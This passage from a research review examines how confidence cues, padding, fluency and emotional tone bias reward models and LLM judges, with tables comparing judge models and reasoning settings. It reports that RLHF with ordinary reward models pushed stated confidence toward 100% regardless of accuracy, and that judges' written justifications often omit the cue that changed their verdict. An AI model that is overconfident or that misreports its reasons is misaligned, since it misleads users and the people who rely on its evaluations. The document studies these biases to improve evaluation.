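A separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues helps explain why boosters seem to add so little. Twenty-five people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer to a question about an obscure capital city, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it about 90% of the time, whether it began with a booster such as "I'm certain it's" or with a plain opening. After a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A plain statement already sounds confident, so a booster adds little. This would fit EMBER's results, in which boosters never raised the acceptance of correct answers.

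But hedges can be useful to readers. In another version of the task, the system hedged when it was wrong and sounded certain when it was right. Across 50 questions, participants made the right choice 97% of the time, mostly by relying on how certain the system sounded. Training that removes hedges would take this information away.

### What reward models prefer

Zhou and colleagues also tested the OpenAssistant reward model directly. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. On this scale, a reply with the average plain score would beat one with the average hedged score 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than the annotators showed.

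The reward model may have amplified a mild preference in its training data, but the test itself could also explain the result. Zhou and colleagues describe each response as an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", without the name of a capital. The reward model may have scored these phrases partly on how acceptable they were as fragments, so the scores are weak evidence about complete answers.

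In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of complete responses, one good and one bad, from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They added a line with a confidence score, which was a random number from 0 to 3 for low confidence or from 7 to 10 for high confidence. All the reward models they tested tended to prefer the high-confidence version of the same response, although the strength of the preference varied.

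Reward models' preference for high confidence is defensible when the response is good, because the confidence is then justified. But the models also preferred high confidence when the response was bad. When Leng and colleagues gave the bad response a high confidence score and the good one a low score, the models chose the bad response much more often than they had without scores.

The result is good evidence of a causal effect, since nothing else in the response changed. It applies less directly to ordinary prose, where writers seldom express their confidence as a number. The preference was weaker without the instruction that asked for a confidence score, so the instruction probably made the number seem more important. Leng and colleagues didn't include responses without a score, so their comparison of high and low confidence can't distinguish a reward for certainty from a penalty for doubt.

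### From the reward model to the trained model

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after RLHF and found signs that RLHF changes how models write. The models used more hedges than boosters before RLHF and more boosters than hedges after it. The reward scores would predict this even though the annotators did not favor boosters. Most of the prompts told the models to express their certainty, and a model that has to use either a hedge or a booster will tend to use the one that training penalized less.

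However, published versions of a model can differ in more than the reward. A comparison by Hosking and colleagues has the same problem. They found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other chatbots with the same quality ratings, but they call this preliminary evidence because the chatbots were trained differently.

Leng and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They made a corrected reward model by training an existing one to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. They then trained Llama3-8B twice on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score, once with the ordinary reward model and once with the corrected one.

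The main measure is calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence it states, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit on its average confidence. The table gives this sum for answers without written reasoning.

| Questions | Accuracy before RLHF | Confidence before RLHF | Confidence after RLHF, ordinary reward model | Confidence after RLHF, corrected reward model |
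|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 12.2% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Science | 87.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| Common sense | 71.8% | 92.6% | 99.7% | 89.1% |
| Common misconceptions | 41.1% | 87.3% | 98.8% | 86.9% |
| Counting objects | 48.3% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0% | 91.1% | 99.6% | 88.7% |

The ordinary reward model raised stated confidence almost to the maximum on all six question sets, while the corrected one left it slightly below its starting point. Accuracy changed by less than 6 points in either run, so a real gain in knowledge can't explain the difference. This step has the best experimental support of all those between human raters and judge models.

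The effect was much smaller when the training prompts did not ask for confidence scores. Leng and colleagues write that standard training made calibration worse, but Llama3-8B's calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. The sum of its accuracy and calibration error rose in all 12, by 0.2 to 2.3 points, but accuracy usually rose more. The model apparently became a little more confident and somewhat more accurate.

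### From a confident model to a biased judge

The idea that training on human ratings also affects how models judge arguments is an inference. A model could learn to avoid hedges in its own answers without marking down other texts for hedging, because writing an answer and grading one are different tasks.

Leng and colleagues also tested Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chatbot trained by direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. Researchers can instead calculate an implicit reward from how much training raised the probability of a response. By this measure, responses that stated high confidence also scored higher. But the measure is based on the chatbot's probability of producing a text, and Leng and colleagues did not ask the chatbot to judge the responses.

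The OpenAssistant reward model and EMBER's judges also shared an order of preference, favouring plain statements over boosted ones and boosted ones over hedged ones. If the judges learned this order from preference data, that could explain why they penalized hedges when EMBER's annotators did not. Annotators who choose between chatbot replies often have no reference answer, so they may treat a hedge as a sign of error. A model that learned this habit from them might keep it even when it has a reference answer.

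Models could also learn to distrust hedges without any human ratings. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with boosters were correct, compared with 32% of those with hedges. If hedges also tend to accompany errors in ordinary text, a model could learn the connection from predicting text. Marking down a hedged answer would then be reasonable only if the judge can't check the content.

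Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by running EMBER on versions of one model saved before and after it learned from human preferences. If the earlier version already penalized hedges as much as the later one, the human ratings would not be the cause. Zahraei and colleagues used this method to trace how belief affects ratings, and the Tulu 3 versions they tested would suit a study of hedges too.

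### Emotional and logical assertiveness inside a model

Researchers can also look for the cue inside the model. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to predict human ratings of how assertive 645 texts were. The texts included Reddit posts, newspaper comments and arguments written by language models, so they are closer to everyday arguments than most texts in research on confidence.

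Tsujimura and Tagade then recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The activations for high- and low-assertiveness texts differed most in the fifth and sixth of its 16 layers. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, the highly assertive texts formed two groups. The researchers used summaries by ChatGPT to label one group "emotional" and the other, which relied on evidence and facts, "logical".

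To test whether the model used this distinction, the researchers removed the activation pattern associated with each group. Removing the emotional pattern made the predictions worse for many kinds of text, including all the low-assertiveness ones, while removing the logical pattern made them worse mainly for the logical texts. The two patterns therefore seem to work at least partly independently.

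Only 25 of the 645 texts counted as highly assertive, so each group was tiny, and the groups were labeled after they were formed. Tsujimura and Tagade had expected to separate certainty from persuasion, but expressions of certainty partly overlapped with the logical group and had little influence on the predictions. With so few texts, the groups could reflect a difference in topic or style unrelated to assertiveness.

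If the division holds up in larger models, experiments that make a text "more confident" may be changing both its certainty and its emotional force. An instruction to write authoritatively and persuasively, like the one Hosking and colleagues used, could add both, and a judge might reward one and penalize the other.

The model in this study predicted assertiveness and didn't rate quality, so the results don't show that either pattern affects a judge model's verdicts. To test that, researchers could use the same technique to remove each pattern from a judge model while it compares plain and hedged versions of the same argument, and see whether its preference for the plain version shrinks.

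## Differences between model families, sizes and reasoning training

Two judge models usually differ in several ways. If GPT-4o reacts less to a cue than Llama-3-8B, the cause could be its size, its developer's methods or its later release. A good test of size compares a large and a small model of the same family. Reasoning training is best tested by comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one built from the same base, but few experiments on style make either comparison.

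### Larger and smaller models

EMBER has the clearest evidence that larger models are less affected by hedges, which influenced Llama-3-8B far more than Llama-3-70B. But hedges also influenced GPT-4o more than Llama-3-70B, so a generally stronger model can still be more affected.

A more accurate model isn't always less sensitive to a cue. *One Bias After Another* reports results for two reward models from one series, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, that chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to school maths problems. The smaller model was right 79.3% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 67.5% when it was verbose. The larger model was more accurate in both conditions, at 84.9% and 71.0%, but its accuracy fell slightly more when the correct solution was verbose (13.9 points against 11.8).

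The effect of emotional tone shows no clear trend with model size either. Lukassen and colleagues tested four Qwen models of known size that return probabilities. When one of two answers took on an emotional tone, the two models with 4 billion parameters changed 39% and 25% of their verdicts beyond chance, and the two with 27 billion both changed 29%. In Chen and Eger's study, emotion hurt more often than it helped for only one of 11 models. That model had 7 billion parameters, while a model from the same family with 0.5 billion followed the majority.

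GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the seven text-writing judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, reacted least to tone. It changed 17 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, compared with 30 for GPT-4o. It also picked the better of two unaltered answers only 86% of the time, compared with 99% for GPT-4o. It may have reacted less to tone because it more often overlooks differences between answers, including differences in clarity.

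Larger size probably helps a judge model most when it can use the extra ability to check the content, as in EMBER. If a judge detects an angry tone and counts it against the argument, there is no reason to expect a more capable judge to apply a smaller penalty.

### One developer's models against another's

The best recent comparison across developers also comes from Lukassen and colleagues, who repeated CALM's tests on five judge models from 2026 and two from 2024. The judges again chose between two correct answers to a maths or science question, one clearer than the other. One of these answers had been rewritten to add padding or an emotional tone. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of verdicts for the rewritten answer.

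| Judge model | Built-in reasoning | Emotional tone, better answer | Padding, better answer | Padding, worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Off | −16 | +9 | +13 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Off | −61 | −4 | +2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | −77 | −19 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Off | −55 | −12 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | −68 | −18 | −1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | −60 | −11 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | −70 | −10 | −1 |

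All five judges from 2026 penalized both cues, although the prompt told them to ignore length. They rarely chose the worse answer in the first place, so its share had little room to fall. The small changes in the last column therefore don't show that padding had no effect.

The two Claude models differ by 13 points on tone, and the whole 2026 group spans 22 points, so a judge's developer only partly predicts its reaction. The text matters more. In a statistical model of the tone test, differences between the prompts account for 90% of the variation in whether a verdict flipped. Some rewrites turned almost every judge against the answer while others turned almost none, perhaps because some made the answer less clear as well as changing its tone.

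Patterns within a model family may not hold from one version to the next. Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash preferred padded answers while Claude Sonnet 4 did not. In the newer test, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 penalized padding to almost the same degree. The two experiments used different texts and prompts, so it is unclear whether the change in Google's results comes from the models or the materials. Soumik's evidence for family differences also comes from only two Gemini models and one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Norman and colleagues describe family patterns in agreement with reference labels and in position bias, but not in responses to style.

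Judges built from the same base model can also react differently. Two of the models that return probabilities, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are retrained versions of Qwen3.8-27B. Padding the better answer lowered its share by 10 points with the original Qwen model, 6 with Clef and 1 with Perplexity Decider. Falsely claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance with the original model, and 26 or 27 more with the retrained versions. The retrained models also used a different answer format and gave no explanation, so training may not be the only cause of these differences.

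*One Bias After Another* reports a similar case among reward models. Two models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 25.0 and 7.5 points of accuracy when the correct solution was the verbose one. A developer who adapts an open model into a judge therefore can't assume that the judge will react to style as the original did.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test of how confidence affects judges from different developers when they choose between right and wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the answers to 500 TruthfulQA questions, using phrases such as "it is definitively established that" in the wrong answer and "it is possible that" in the right one. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Google's Gemma 4 26B 92.8%, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, 92.4%. Judges from 2024 scored between 52%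 and 90% in EMBER's comparable pairing, but on different questions.

It is unclear from these scores how many of the mistakes came from the wording, because Yin and colleagues do not report accuracy on unaltered answers. A warning about assertive phrasing reduced the errors of gpt-oss-120b from 38 to 20 and those of Gemma from 36 to 18, while Claude's stayed at 5, which is some evidence that the wording caused mistakes in the first two models. However, the hedged answer was always the right one, so a judge that overreacted to the warning would also have improved.

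Gemma did no worse than gpt-oss-120b on confidence but did worse than both other models on length and emotion. On school maths answers chosen to test for length preference, it was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 94.0% and 95.0% for the others. Weaker maths could explain that gap just as well as a stronger preference for long answers could. A judge that handles one cue well may still handle another badly, so a single robustness score for each model would hide differences between cues.

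### Reasoning-trained and ordinary models

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Llama 3.3-70B with R1-70b, a version of it trained to reason. GPT-4o served as another ordinary judge.

The models picked the better of two chatbot replies in four sets of replies, and a pick counted as correct if it matched the original dataset's preference. They also picked one of ten options for each question in four sets of exam questions on maths, chemistry, history and psychology, which is closer to answering a question than to judging a text. The researchers ran each test three times and averaged the results.

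The study tested four cues: a false statement that most people favoured the wrong option, an invented expert or source supporting that option, position, and an irrelevant sentence such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend". None of these changes how confident, long, fluent or emotional an argument is, so the study bears on those cues only indirectly.

The table gives the average change in accuracy for the first two cues, in percentage points, over the four sets of each kind.

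| Judge model | False majority, chatbot replies | False majority, exam questions | False authority, chatbot replies | False authority, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −32.5 | −3.3 | −0.3 | −22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −20.5 | −2.3 | +2.5 | −11.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | −36.5 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −13.8 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | −27.8 | −3.0 | +3.0 | −19.8 |
| GPT-4o | −7.3 | −1.0 | +5.3 | −6.5 |

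Wang and colleagues' figures for chatbot replies suggest that reasoning models were more robust to a false majority than ordinary ones, although they write that reasoning models were no more robust. Each reasoning model lost less accuracy on average than its ordinary counterpart, and the same was true in seven of the eight individual comparisons. However, GPT-4o lost far less than either reasoning model, so the difference between developers was larger than the effect of reasoning training.

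On exam questions with a false authority, R1 lost about half as much accuracy as V3, but R1-70b lost more than Llama 3.3-70B. R1's advantage may come mainly from knowing more of the answers. Before the authority was added, it got 94% of the maths questions right, while V3 got 60%. Cai and colleagues likewise found that persuasive explanations had less effect on questions their judges could already answer.

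Position affected DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, the most. On one set of replies, it picked the better reply 93% of the time when that reply came second but only 39% when it came first. R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, did so 85% and 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues say that preferring the last option is typical of reasoning models, though they note that V3 does it too. In their data, the preference looks more like a trait of DeepSeek's models that reasoning training reduced.

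The irrelevant sentence also did less harm to the reasoning models. When it concerned the better reply, accuracy on the same set fell by 30 points for V3 and 12 for R1, and by 20 for Llama 3.3-70B and 4 for R1-70b. (The paper's text gives R1's loss as 18%, but that is the average for all five models.)

Wang and colleagues also tested something closer to a surface cue. They suspected that reasoning models treat later text as the result of earlier deliberation, so they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two replies. DeepSeek's models then chose the second reply more often. The phrase adds no reason for either reply, but it resembles the deliberation that reasoning models write out. An argument written as a visible train of thought might benefit too, although this test placed the phrase between the replies, not inside one.

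Small differences in this study deserve little weight. Without any cue, R1-70b answered 37% of the maths questions correctly in the majority test and 57% in the authority test. For both reasoning models, the majority-test results for history are also identical to those for psychology, which suggests a copying error.

### Switching reasoning on in one model

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, avoided differences between models by testing each judge in two modes, working through the problem before answering and answering directly. The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Comparing the modes isolates the effect of reasoning before a verdict but not the effect of reasoning training, because each model has had the same training in both modes.

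The judges picked the better of two responses from RewardBench, seeing each pair in both orders. Jayarao and colleagues compared the reasoning mode with several ways to help a model that answers directly. They gave that model three, five or seven solved examples, a list of criteria, or a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tried combining several of the model's verdicts. The table shows average accuracy over the benchmark's four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety, and reasoning tasks.

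| Model size (parameters) | Direct answer | Seven examples | Reference answer | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 51.9% | 56.4% | 50.7% | 62.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 67.6% | 71.8% | 70.9% | 77.9% |
| 4 billion | 79.1% | 83.6% | 85.3% | 89.7% |

Reasoning added about 10 points at every size, and the 1.7-billion model with reasoning nearly matched the 4-billion model without it. For the 4-billion model, reasoning took about 1.8 times as much computation as a direct answer, while giving it seven examples took about eight times as much. The main exception was safety, where a list of criteria worked better than reasoning for the two larger models.

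Some comparisons in the difficult chat category pair a correct answer with a well-written wrong one. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in this category from 60.1% to 78.8%, but the smallest model's only from 44.5% to 46.6%. Reasoning may therefore help a judge reject well-written wrong answers only if the model is already capable enough.

Jayarao and colleagues tested the effect of length by having another model lengthen the worse response in each pair. They ran this test only on the 4-billion-parameter model and only with pairs that had checkable answers. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 73.9 without reasoning to 83.5 with it. Its score rose from 59.5 to 71.9 on difficult chat and from 88.3 to 95.1 on reasoning tasks. The researchers call this score consistency in one place and accuracy in another.

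A control in the same study casts doubt on whether this gain shows that reasoning weakens a preference for length. When the researchers instead added an irrelevant sentence about an assistant who volunteers at an animal shelter, reasoning raised the average for the same two categories from 84.3 to 92.8. That is a gain of 8.6 points, compared with 9.6 for the longer response. Most of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning making the judge steadier in general, rather than less influenced by length. The researchers also lengthened only the worse response, which can hide a penalty for length.

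More reasoning does not reliably reduce bias in other settings either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen for general cognitive biases, with reasoning limits of 0 to 8,192 tokens. No family's reasoning model was less biased than its ordinary counterpart, and no model's bias reliably declined as it reasoned for longer. These tests did not ask the models to judge writing style, so they are only a reason not to assume that reasoning solves the problem.

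### Asking for an explanation is different

Asking a judge model to explain its verdict changes only the prompt, whereas reasoning training changes how the model works through problems generally, so results for one don't necessarily apply to the other.

In Lukassen and colleagues' tests of tone and padding, all seven judges that write text explained their choice before stating it, and the recent ones still penalized emotional answers heavily. Soumik's step-by-step prompt increased the preference for padding in four of five judges. In EMBER, asking Llama-3-70B to reason first reduced the harm from hedges when it compared answers directly but increased it when it graded answers one at a time.

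An explanation also may not show what influenced the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measured how often swapping a cue changed the verdict and how often the written justification mentioned that cue. The justifications often omitted the cue behind the change, so reading them is a poor way to check for bias. A reasoning model's written reasoning may be more informative. Wang and colleagues found that R1's reasoning started with independent assessments of the replies and then gradually shifted to the claimed majority's choice. But this also shows that longer reasoning can end up justifying a bias.

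Asking for a specific check on the verdict has worked better than asking for an explanation. Yin and colleagues had each judge check its first verdict for a named bias, then decide again. On the assertive and hedged answers, this reduced gpt-oss-120b's errors from 38 to 19 and Gemma's from 36 to 19. The check was less effective against invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected only 28 of its 106 mistakes, usually because it identified the citation as fake but still labeled its first verdict unbiased.

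Reasoning-trained models do not clearly benefit more than other models from an instruction to check for bias. Wang and colleagues concluded that the instruction worked particularly well for reasoning models, but the gains in their test of false majorities were mixed. On chatbot replies, accuracy rose by 7 points for the reasoning model R1 and 0 for V3, but by 17 for the reasoning model R1-70b and 21 for Llama 3.3-70B. On chemistry questions, it rose by 11 points for R1 and 13 for V3, and by 4 for R1-70b and 3 for Llama 3.3-70B.

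### The reported differences by cue

The table below collects comparisons between models for each of the four cues. The metrics differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Cue | Models compared | Text judged | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Llama-3-8B; Llama-3-70B | Correct short answers (EMBER) | Fall in acceptance when hedged | 47.2 points; 3.0 points |
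| Confidence | Claude Opus 4.6; Gemma 4 26B; gpt-oss-120b | Hedged right and assertive wrong answers (Yin and colleagues) | Accuracy | 99.0%; 92.8%; 92.4% |
| Fluency | GPT-4; Claude-1 | Answers to general questions (Wu and Aji) | Elo points lost to grammar mistakes | 711; 416 |
| Length | Gemini 2.5 Pro; Llama 3.3-70B; Claude Sonnet 4 | Padded answers on mixed topics (Soumik) | Signed bias score | +0.40; +0.44; −0.12 |
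| Length | Qwen3-4B, reasoning off; on | Pairs with a lengthened worse response (Jayarao and colleagues) | Consistency | 73.9; 83.5 |
| Emotion | GPT-3.5 Turbo; five judges of 2026 | Maths and science answers (Lukassen and colleagues) | Change in share of verdicts for the better answer | −16 points; −55 to −77 points |
| Emotion | 11 models, from 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o | Political and everyday arguments (Chen and Eger) | Whether emotion helped more often than it hurt | Yes for all except Qwen2.5-7B |

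Only the last row of the table involves arguments. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used research papers, which are similar to arguments. Hedging lowered the papers' ratings much more with some judge models than with others, but that study also had only one or two models per developer.

Tests of tone and padding on judges from the second half of 2026 have covered only maths and science answers, and the judges used little or no built-in reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash reasoned at a low setting, and the effects of tone on them (−77 and −60 points) fall on either side of the average for the three judges that did not reason (−64). No published experiment appears to have switched reasoning on and off in a current frontier judge while changing an argument's confidence, length or emotional tone. A simple experiment could fill this gap by having the same judge rate the same rewritten arguments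 several times at each of several reasoning settings.
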